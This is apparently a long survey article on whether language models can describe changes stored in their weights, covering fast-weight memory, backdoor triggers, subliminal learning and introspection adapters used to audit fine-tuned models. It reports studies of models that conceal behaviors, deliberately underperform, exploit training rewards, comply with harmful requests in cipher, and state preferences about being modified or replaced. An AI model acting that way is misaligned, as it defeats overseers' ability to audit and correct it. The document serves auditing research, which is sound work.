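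Naming the trigger is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues' models failed to do this, mainly because of the "reversal curse": a model that has learned to produce B after A often can't produce A when given B. The models had learned to go from trigger to behavior, but naming the trigger required going from behavior to trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* tried adding reversed training examples, in which the bad behavior comes before a prompt containing the trigger, but this did not work reliably in the two models tested, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters.

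A fast-weight matrix has a similar asymmetry. After the first write in the two-by-two example, the matrix [[2, 0], [1, 0]] returns the value (2, 1) for the key (1, 0). If the layer queries it with the value (2, 1), it returns (4, 2), which is twice the value, not the key. Recovering the key would require multiplying by the transposed matrix, which these layers don't do. A model that has stored "Tuesday" under "meeting" might therefore answer "When is the meeting?" but not "Why are you avoiding Tuesday?", unless it also stored "meeting" under "Tuesday".

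Sometimes training suppresses the words a report would need. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes, without mentioning a ban. One version was trained to imitate recipes in which software had replaced these ingredients, and another was rewarded for leaving them out. The share of dishes with none of the five rose from 4 percent to about 90 percent. Agarwal then asked the models which ingredients a traditional chef would use that they would avoid. The original model, which had no ban, named 0.48 of the five on average. The model trained by imitation named 0.16, and the one trained by reward named 0.07.

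Training had made the names of the banned ingredients unlikely in any context, and a model can't report a ban on garlic without saying "garlic". This fairly ordinary effect explains why the memory appears to guide behavior without being reported. When the models were asked what a professional chef would use, the share of dishes for which they named at least one banned ingredient also fell, from 93 percent to 36 and 14 percent. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the imitation data did not help.

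Agarwal got much better results by asking a trained model which ingredients it would personally use. Its lists predicted what it left out of its recipes with 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. The question comes close to asking for a recipe, so the model could answer by choosing ingredients as it would for one. An auditor could compare the lists with ordinary recipes and work out the ban, which the model failed to state when asked directly.

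### Preferences that no one could guess

A model trained on insecure code might call itself insecure because the two ideas often occur together in text. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled out such associations with random numbers. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each five weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height and floor area. An option's score was the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area −40, a condo rated 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area scores 72 − 20 = 52 and beats one rated 0.4 and 0.1, which scores 32 − 4 = 28.

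Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each of 100 characters. Each character had assigned weights for the features of the options, but these weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, which closely matched the assigned ones. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

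Common sense can't explain this, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't infer a preference from earlier choices, because they had none in view. The original models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

Further training on accurate reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports of preferences that nobody had trained into the models. For 100 new characters, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The models therefore learned something more general than the right numbers for particular characters.

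A stored fact could still produce these reports. While learning to choose condos with high ceilings for Macbeth, a model might also learn the statement "Macbeth cares a lot about ceiling height" and repeat it without drawing on whatever drives its choices, as a person might say "I'm a cautious driver" from habit. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The use of characters makes it easier to imagine, since the stored statement need not be about the model. To rule it out, researchers would have to change the mechanism behind the choices and see whether the report changes too.

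Binder, Chua and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character of the reply they would give to a certain prompt. They also trained other models on the same facts about the first model. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35 percent, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

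Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, without any new questions about itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. If it had relied on fixed facts about its former self, its predictions should have matched the old behavior more often. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story the model would write. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would give in when a user challenged them. GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy, compared with 74.5 percent for Llama's predictions about itself.

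Simulating its own behavior would be a useful way for a model to access a fast-weight memory. To predict which day it would suggest for a call, the model could send its memory much the same queries as when it makes the suggestion. It might then correctly say "I would suggest Monday" without knowing that the reason was a meeting on Tuesday.

### A fondness for cats learned from numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. Researchers filter out any reference to the trait and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student then names cats as its favorite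 animal more often, and may even answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The student reports the preference when asked for its favorite animal, which is how researchers detect the trait. It might be unable to report that training changed the preference, or that the cause was a list of numbers. No published study appears to have asked students about this. Asking the student reveals more about the preference than reading its training data, which contains nothing about cats, but only if someone thinks to ask about animals.

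The effect is also less general than the original demonstrations might suggest. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced it and extended it to other traits and to chess moves, but the strength of the effect varied, and one model showed almost none.

### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

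*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence against reliable self-description. It studied 12 ordinary models from six developers, rather than models given a tendency for an experiment, using nine sets of tests that covered behavior such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each exam subject. The researchers then asked the model to predict its own rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 percent for every subject.

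Across all the tests, the models' predictions from a description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their behavior. Blandfort and Pawar then showed them the exact test questions and compared several ways of predicting the same behavior:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
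| Other models, each asked about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models' predictions were no less accurate when the question was about AI agents in general than when it was about the model itself, and other models' self-descriptions fitted a model better than its own. Yet on at least some tests there was something specific to know, since nearly all the reliable variation on those about following company policies was particular to the individual model. Asking a model about itself consistently made the answer more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behavior 0.15 lower than when the question was about AI agents in general. Larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not detectably better at describing themselves.

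These results can be reconciled with those of Plunkett and colleagues. A model can answer "Would you lie under pressure?" by repeating what it has read about AI assistants, whatever its own habits are. It can't do the same for Macbeth's preferences about ceilings, because no text describes them. Blandfort and Pawar add that a model computes its answer to a single prompt in one pass through its layers, whereas a rate across many situations exists only as a policy in the weights, not in any single pass. A preference weight may be an intermediate case, because the model applies it each time it makes a choice.

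Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior in the records, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement in prediction did not extend broadly to other tests.

A model might give the same ready-made answers when asked about fast weights, though this is less likely if the question is about the meeting itself than if it is about memory in general.

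### When a choice and a report share a mechanism

A fine-tuned model's correct description of itself may come from the same stored information as its behavior or from a separate stored statement. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the model to distinguish the two. They trained Qwen3 models on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done, but never trained them to report those preferences.

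The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to its assigned preferences long before it could report them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, or about 32,000 choices, the preference weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate, and those of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to be the reverse of the truth.

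The delay did not occur in every setting. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters either learned to choose and report at the same time or remained poor at reporting. When the large Qwen model could write out its reasoning before answering, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. This may be because a model can work through some choices in its reasoning and infer its preferences from them. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on only one training run.

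The accuracy of the reports depended heavily on which layers held the preferences. In the large Qwen model, the information behind accurate reports was five or six layers earlier than it had been when reports were poor. Atkinson and colleagues then varied which layers they trained in a 40-layer model that had reported inaccurately when they trained all of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate with adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but had almost no relation to its choices with adapters in only the last 20 or fewer. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. An adapter in a single early layer let Gemma describe a numerical function it had learned from examples, while adapters in all layers did not.

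To test whether choices and reports share a mechanism, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to each. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in poor ones, where 1 means an identical pattern. In the accurate reporters, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38. In the poor reporters, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended on layer 49, which comes too late to influence layer 38.

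Atkinson and colleagues checked this by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that their reports draw on the information behind their choices, and it counts against the idea that the reports come from a wholly separate stored statement. The method can't yet settle individual cases, because the two groups' scores overlap. Within a single model, the similarity scores were only weakly related to how accurately it reported each character's preferences.

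### From thousands of examples to one passage

These experiments rule out the idea that storing something in weights is enough to prevent a model from reporting it. They also show that a model's behavior can change well before it can report the change accurately, which is a concern for fast weights. The large Qwen model's reports were still poor after it had seen about 320 choices per character, whereas a sentence about a meeting gives a fast-weight layer only a handful of writes. After Song, Chen and colleagues trained their models on a made-up access code for a single gradient step, the models could not produce the code at all.

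The location of the updated layers may matter too. TTT-E2E updates feedforward layers only in the last quarter of its blocks, and adapters confined to the last quarter of Atkinson and colleagues' 40-layer model led to uninformative reports. Kimi K3 has fast-weight layers throughout its stack, so there is more opportunity for later layers to convert what earlier ones retrieve into words. Researchers could test this with the state-swapping experiment from the previous section by replacing the fast weights in early and late layers separately.

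A fact about one meeting also differs from a tendency such as taking risks. Fine-tuning could shift Gemma toward a concept it already had and had connected to words like "cautious". A model has no existing direction for a particular user's meeting on a particular Tuesday. A fast-weight layer can write that new association in a single step, but the model still needs the right query to report it.

The outer loop could make up for some of the missing repetition. In fine-tuning, a model could report each new preference only after training on examples of that preference. The outer loop teaches a model to write and read facts in general, so the model might be able to report a fact from a single sentence if that training had included similar questions.

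## Training a model to describe a change in its weights

A model's unaided reports may be poor because it lacks practice rather than information. Fine-tuning rarely requires a model to describe what the fine-tuning changed, so further training might teach it to do so. Several groups have tried this since 2025. They make the weight changes themselves, so they have a correct description of each one to train on. All of these experiments change slow weights, mostly with adapters.

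### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a topic, such as American basketball, and fine-tune a copy of a model to bring it up. They save the change as a small adapter and repeat this for thousands of topics.
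2. They add one of these saved changes to the original model, along with a second adapter that is the same for every topic.
3. They ask, "What topic were you trained on?" and take a gradient step that makes the right answer more likely. Only the second adapter changes. The original weights and the saved change stay fixed.
4. After training, they attach the second adapter to a model with an unfamiliar change and ask the same question.

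To make the topics hard to discover, Goel and colleagues made each model mention its topic only when a message began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. They made 4,760 such weight changes and held back 100 for testing. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the DIT adapter and 1.21 without it. Asking the model 20 ordinary questions and guessing the topic from its replies scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as asking 20 questions that included the secret code, which an auditor wouldn't normally have. It also scored at least 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the code, although its training included no triggers of that kind.

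In a second test, each weight change came from training on 100 invented news stories about one event, and the model had to produce a headline that none of the stories contained. Qwen3-4B scored 4.22 with an adapter trained for this task and 1.00 without one. This test is closer to remembering a fact about a meeting, though the model had 100 stories to learn from.

Each adapter worked only on the kind of change it had trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the secret digits that act as the trigger, instead of the topic. These adapters failed on all 100 test cases in each of five models. The researchers suggest that a model can name a topic by producing some version of the behavior, but may have to run a detector backwards to name the trigger, which can be much harder. They call this explanation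 partly speculation, but it is consistent with the difficulty fine-tuned models have in reporting triggers unaided.

The DIT adapter works on activations, like any other part of the network, and doesn't receive a list of the changed weights. A saved rank-1 change b aᵀ adds b (a·x) to a layer's output for the input x. If a·x is zero for every token of the question, the change adds nothing at that layer, and no adapter can report it from that layer's output. But an adapter in an earlier layer can alter x, so it could learn to produce activations that make a·x nonzero for many different saved changes, much as a fast-weight layer can learn to produce a useful query. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapters mainly interpret the weights or the activations that the weights produce.

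### Introspection Adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended DIT to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to much more varied changes. They fine-tuned hundreds of models with behaviors such as playing down fire risks or introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one shared adapter to describe these behaviors in the first person when asked general questions about the model's unusual habits. As in DIT, the original weights and the behavior adapters stayed fixed. A further stage of preference training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

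The adapter then faced models that other researchers had built by other methods, some of which had learned to deny their behavior:

| Models tested | Result with the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, 56 models that conceal one of 14 behaviors | An AI investigator identified the behavior 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool, 44% with the best tool that examines internals |
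| Nine models that answer harmful requests in cipher | The top five guesses included the harmful compliance 57.8% of the time | None given |
| One model that exploits flaws in its training reward | It admitted 16 of 52 behaviors | 2 without the adapter |
| Two models that deliberately underperform | 33.0% of answers claimed underperformance | 15.8% for AuditBench models without this behavior |

With the adapter, the cipher models said that they complied with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce. The secret digits in Goel and colleagues' experiment were also part of the user's message. Both results suggest that a model can more easily report what a change makes it produce than what the change makes it recognize. In a fast-weight layer, the value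 might likewise be easier to report than the key. The model that exploited its reward admitted many separate habits but never their aim of scoring well with the reward model.

False reports are common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models without the behaviors it was trained on, it tended to produce descriptions from its training set. The problem was worst with the original Llama model. At the rates in the table, a single claim of deliberate underperformance only about doubles the odds that the model does underperform deliberately, so it is weak evidence. The reports also depended on the mix of training examples. Adapters averaged 25.6 percent correct reports on AuditBench models with harmful traits when the mix included models with harmless roles, and 40.5 percent when it did not.

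Developers often need to know about changes that nobody intended. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how each differed from its original on 1,523 safety prompts. They used the measured differences as the right answers. They also changed the adapter. A standard adapter receives only the layer's input, x, while theirs receives the original layer's output and the fine-tuning's contribution separately. Their adapter was generally better than the standard one at judging whether a model had become safer or riskier, including for models and types of risk absent from its training data.

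### Imprint Reader

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a whole model to read weight changes. They began with two copies of Qwen3-14B. One copy learned a single fact or tendency from eight question-and-answer pairs, in 64 gradient steps. They subtracted the original weights from this copy's new weights and added the difference to the other copy, the Reader. They then trained the Reader to state what the first copy had learned. The difference stayed fixed during this training, and only the Reader's own weights changed. For each new example, they replaced the difference with another.

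The prompts to the Reader, such as "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced", gave no hint of the content. In a quarter of the training examples, the difference was zero or random noise, and the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. Chen and colleagues also discarded facts that the original model could already recall and those that the first copy still couldn't recall after training. If the Reader failed to read a fact, the reason therefore couldn't be that the weights had never stored it.

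In testing, the Reader generated 100 descriptions for each of 100 new facts and 100 new tendencies. At least one description was complete and correct for 2 percent of the facts and 16 percent of the tendencies. In practice, the Reader would be even less useful than these figures suggest, because someone who didn't know the answer would have to pick out a correct description from the 100.

The Reader extracted some information that its descriptions rarely showed. Chen and colleagues measured the probability it gave to the correct description when it had the matching weight change, another change of the same type, or no change. The matching change lowered the loss by 0.1255 per token compared with the other change, making each token of the description about 13 percent more likely. Over 20 tokens, that would make the whole description about 12 times as likely, though it could still be very improbable.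 Even the other change made each token about 10 percent more likely than no change did, so part of the benefit did not depend on the specific content of the change.

Chen and colleagues also used the Reader's gradients to edit the original model, choosing 0.5 percent of the rows in its weight matrices and setting them to zero. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 57.9 to 64.1 percent when the target description was about maintaining safety, and fell to 55.4 percent when it was about relaxing refusals. Gradients from the original Qwen model did not distinguish between the two aims.

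The Reader scored lower than DIT partly because their tasks differed. A DIT adapter always gave the same kind of answer, such as a topic, and could earn partial credit. The Reader had to state a complete proposition, often from science or mathematics, without knowing the subject. It did worse on specific facts than on tendencies, and a model reporting on its fast-weight memory would mostly need to report specific facts.

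### Self-knowledge or an instrument

DIT, introspection adapters and the Reader of Chen and colleagues all answer with a network that combines the original model, the change to be described, and an addition trained for reading that change. Let θ₀ be the original weights and Δ the change to be described. With DIT or an introspection adapter A, the network that answers has the weights θ₀ + Δ + A. The Reader starts from θ₀ and learns a change R, so with Δ added its weights are θ₀ + R + Δ. Chen and colleagues present their method as a reversal of the earlier ones, since a reader examines the change instead of the changed model describing itself. But because the networks are built from the same kinds of parts, the setup alone can't make one a case of self-knowledge and the other an instrument.

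The argument for self-knowledge is that models need very little training to describe a change in their weights. In Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector to the activations in a single layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by about 2.4. A rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 69 percent of the full adapter's performance. The vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain the individual answers. They must come from each model's own weights, in a form that its later layers can already put into words. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out an ability the model already has. In their Qwen3 experiments, success on unseen behaviors rose from 37.7 percent with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent with 14 billion. Without an adapter, success stayed below 10 percent at every size.

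*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports this view with evidence about computations rather than weight changes. It reports that models trained to explain their own internal processes did so better than other models trained to explain those processes, even when the other models were more capable.

But that paper also found that a model explains another better the more similar the two are. A model's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come from a good match between the explainer and what it explains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage after training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behavior and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own. That experiment did not involve reading a weight change, so it bears only indirectly on introspection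 adapters.

A description can also sound informed without depending on a model's internals. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that standard tests of describing activations in words can be passed without access to the activations. Goel and colleagues argue that their test avoids this problem because the weight change is the only possible source of the hidden topic. Their argument is convincing for topics chosen at random, but much less so for a report such as "I play down risks" from an adapter trained on many harmful models.

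Singh and colleagues also object that fine-tuning a model for an introspection task may give it a special mechanism for that task instead of revealing a general ability. They note that a classifier can read the sentiment of a text from a model's internal states, and nobody takes this as evidence of introspection. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, which requires knowledge that a model could not have derived from its training data. They leave that test to future work.

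Such a test could follow Atkinson and colleagues, who compared the adapter parts behind a model's choices with those behind its reports. Researchers could attach an introspection adapter to a fine-tuned model and check whether the parts of the weight change that drive its behavior also drive its description. A large overlap would mean that the adapter lets the model report the cause of its behavior, while a small one would mean that the adapter detects some by-product of training, as a doctor might diagnose a disease from a rash.

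Current evidence suggests that the information comes from the fine-tuned model, but much of the skill of stating it comes from the added training. An auditor who knows the error rate of the resulting reports can use them wherever the skill comes from. The source of the skill matters more in the model's ordinary conversations, where the adapter is absent and the model still can't report the change.

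### A model that examines itself with code

A model can also learn about its weights by measuring them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python session. The model could run code up to 200 times per session and use 20 runs of the network to test an edit or record activations. The software blocked gradients and optimizers, so the model had to choose every edit itself.

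The researchers' report showed the main problem from the start, since many answers ran out of space before they finished. In one session, the model compared its activations at different points in an answer that never ended and found that they returned to nearly the same state every 32 tokens, the length of a passage the answer kept repeating. It weakened the direction in its activations that seemed to cause the loop, but this didn't help on a broader set of problems, so it withdrew the edit.

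Fan and colleagues later ran eight sessions with an extra check on reserved problems. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew or made no edit in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent.

In this edit, Qwen3.5-27B changed how its fast weights fade, without reading anything stored in them. It raised a parameter called the time-step bias in all 48 of its Gated DeltaNet layers. By its own account, this made the layers forget faster, so that long reasoning got stuck less often.

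In another experiment, Fan and colleagues copied the model and replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The model's first hypothesis was that the damage was in the earliest layers. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 for a matrix in layer 30 and no more than about 162 for any other matrix it measured. After the model capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, the copy solved 33 percent of unseen problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Capping the values in the damaged matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55 percent.

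The model was running on undamaged weights and learned about the damage from numbers that its code printed, which is more like reading a scan of one's own brain than remembering something. The procedure doesn't require a model to examine itself. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier blog post in which a stronger model used similar methods to fix a smaller model's loops. The measurements showed where something was wrong, but not what any weight had stored. Smaller models failed even at this. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

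### What a reader of fast weights would need

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a model to describe its fast-weight states. The closest attempt is Kim and Kothari's training with delayed questions, which improved answers about events in a text but included no questions about what the memory contained.

Training examples would be much easier to produce than for fine-tuned models. Goel and colleagues had to fine-tune a separate adapter for every topic, whereas a fast-weight model produces a new state each time it reads a passage, and the passage supplies the right description. A researcher could save the states from many thousands of passages and load each one into a copy of the model with an empty key-value cache. An adapter could then learn to answer a general question such as "What have you read?" while the slow weights stayed fixed. Before training the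 adapter, the researcher should discard any passage whose saved state doesn't help the model use the passage's content, as Chen and colleagues did with their facts.

However, a single passage might leave too weak a trace in the weights for a model to describe. The Reader failed on nearly all facts even though each had gone through 64 gradient steps. An outer loop that has trained a model to store facts in one reading might make up for this, but nobody has tested it.

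The saved state would have to include every fast-weight layer, because what later layers write depends on what earlier ones have read. An adapter for fast weights may also need to act early, since Shenoy and colleagues' single-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the network and worse after it.

Each Gated DeltaNet head updates its state once per token (*OneLA*, 2026), so the state also changes while the model answers. A long question and answer could therefore weaken an old entry, even without interference from new ones. The researcher could prevent this by setting the forgetting gate to 1 and the write strength to 0 during the question, which leaves the state unchanged. The model was not originally trained to run this way, so the adapter would have to learn with the same settings.

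In a real conversation, the reader would need to describe memories that later text has partly overwritten. Its training should therefore include states saved at different distances after the passage. The right answer would change with distance, from "a meeting on Tuesday" to "some meeting" and finally to nothing. The researcher can't tell from the original text when each answer applies, and would have to measure what the state still lets the model do. Training would also need empty states and states from unrelated texts, or the reader might learn to report meetings that never occurred.

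Subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights isolates the change from fine-tuning, because the starting weights are known and fixed. But subtracting one fast-weight state from a later one generally doesn't isolate what a passage added to the memory, as Ramesh showed for deletion, so a reader of the memory would have to work with complete states.

TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT may be the easiest systems to start with. Both store information from a text in ordinary feedforward matrices, and both begin each text from known weights. The change in weights after one passage has the same form as a fine-tuning update, so researchers could add it to a reader model much as Chen and colleagues did.

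## Self-knowledge in a model that keeps learning

A model that keeps learning after release keeps changing, so its description of itself can become stale. Suppose an assistant abandons a correct answer in 10 percent of cases when a user objects, and after a month of updates it does so in 40 percent. If it still reports 10 percent, its self-description is stale, because it matches the model's earlier behavior but not its present behavior. If it reports 40 percent, the self-description is up to date. If it reported 0 percent at release and still does, the self-description is wrong but not stale, because it was never accurate.

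The last case may be common, because Blandfort and Pawar found that ordinary models mostly describe themselves in terms that would fit any assistant. To detect staleness, a researcher has to measure a model's behavior before and after an update and compare both measurements with the model's description of itself after the update.

### Why an account might go stale

The argument that updates make a model's self-descriptions outdated depends on four claims: the model learns its account of itself at a particular time, later updates change its behavior, those updates do not change the account, and the model repeats the account when asked instead of working it out again.

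Training can give a model an account of itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on plain statements about what it is changed the preferences it stated about being modified or replaced. The experiments did not test whether the models would act on those preferences, so the training may have changed their statements more than their behavior.

Updates also change behavior in ways nobody intended. Yoshida and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data made models refuse fewer harmful requests, agree with users more or admit the limits of their knowledge less often. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that updating a model's weights while it is in use can weaken its safety training.

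The claim that updates don't change a model's account of itself is weakest for fine-tuning. An update can change what a model says about itself even if the training data never mentions the model, because the same weights produce all its answers. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that, when their fine-tuned models learned new preferences, training might also have updated a stored fact about those preferences. In that case, the models' reports would be up to date even though the models hadn't observed anything about themselves.

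The claim is more plausible for a separate fast-weight memory. The slow weights, which presumably hold most of the model's account of itself, don't change during use. The memory's contents can affect that account only if a question about the model produces queries that retrieve them. TTT-E2E is closer to fine-tuning in this respect.

Whether a model works out its answers about itself afresh seems to depend on the question. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions of its own short answers tended to change to match, though the result was weaker for GPT-3.5. General tendencies are harder for a model to work out. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 questions about its answers to single prompts, which raised its accuracy on new such questions from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its actual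 behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. An update could therefore leave a model able to predict its next answer but with an outdated idea of how it usually behaves.

After an update, a model may be able to answer questions it couldn't answer before, and its sense of what it knows should change too. According to *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), research on continual learning usually doesn't test this. In the paper's experiments, training a model specifically to judge what it knows improved that judgment, while accuracy on new questions rose only from 0.679 to 0.699. This suggests that learning new facts is at least partly separate from learning that one knows them.

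### Self-descriptions across successive updates

The most direct evidence comes from the GPT-4.1 models that Vaugrante and colleagues made misaligned with wrong trivia answers or insecure code and then realigned. The table gives averages over three model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training data | Measure | After misalignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
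| Trivia | Harmful intentions the model states | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia | Harmfulness the model ascribes to itself | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmfulness of answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Harmful intentions the model states | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code | Harmfulness the model ascribes to itself | 0.36 | 0.23 |

These accounts changed after the models were realigned. In the code models, self-rated and measured harmfulness both fell by a little over a third. In the trivia models, the accounts changed more than the behavior did. The averages hide some failures, such as the smallest code model, which was slightly more harmful after realignment (0.23) than before (0.21).

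A model can also become harmful while its account of itself stays largely favorable. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad advice or code. They showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100 percent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet when asked each question ten times, these last three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the questions, respectively.

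Given one of its own answers and an invented alternative, the insecure-code model also identified its own 97 percent of the time if the answer was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time if it was very harmful. A preliminary analysis found that the directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment in the models' activations were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that an update can change one without the other.

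These three models come close to the stale case, since they described themselves roughly as the original model would have. But their ratings of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41. An auditor would have noticed a change by asking for a rating, but not by asking the models to choose between two descriptions.

The order of updates also affects how a model behaves and describes itself. Weckauff and colleagues also trained models on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious. When this training came after the harmful advice, both harmful behavior and self-rated misalignment fell. When it came first, the models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the advice alone, but behaved about the same. So two models that behave similarly can describe themselves differently because of earlier training.

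Training a model to report its current behavior can also change that behavior, as happened in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. They trained models on records of how often each had answered yes to various kinds of questions. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its earlier behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior, so they were slightly out of date. Llama 3.3 70B's behavior changed the most, yet its predictions fitted its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74). Gemma 4 31B's behavior changed very little, and its predictions fitted both about equally well. A developer could repeat the procedure until the predictions match the behavior, but each round requires new measurements and may change the behavior again.

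### What lasts in current systems

All of these experiments changed slow weights. In deployed systems, fast weights seldom last long enough to cause the same problem, because operators normally start each new text with a fresh memory. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses "continual learning" to mean learning within a single text. The memory it describes starts at zero and has separate controls for how strongly it learns and how quickly it forgets.

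*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) orders the changes a system can undergo during deployment by how long they last. Revised answers disappear when the task ends, and updates to weights during use last for a session. Changes to prompts, skill files and memory stores can accumulate indefinitely. Both people and the model can read and edit these, which makes it much easier to keep an up-to-date account of them.

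Lasting updates to the weights during use are mostly a proposal. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a system that writes each new context into the model's weights as it arrives, and the model learns where in the network to store it. In such a system, a conversation in March could affect an answer in June even if no text from March remained.

### An assistant that has grown more agreeable

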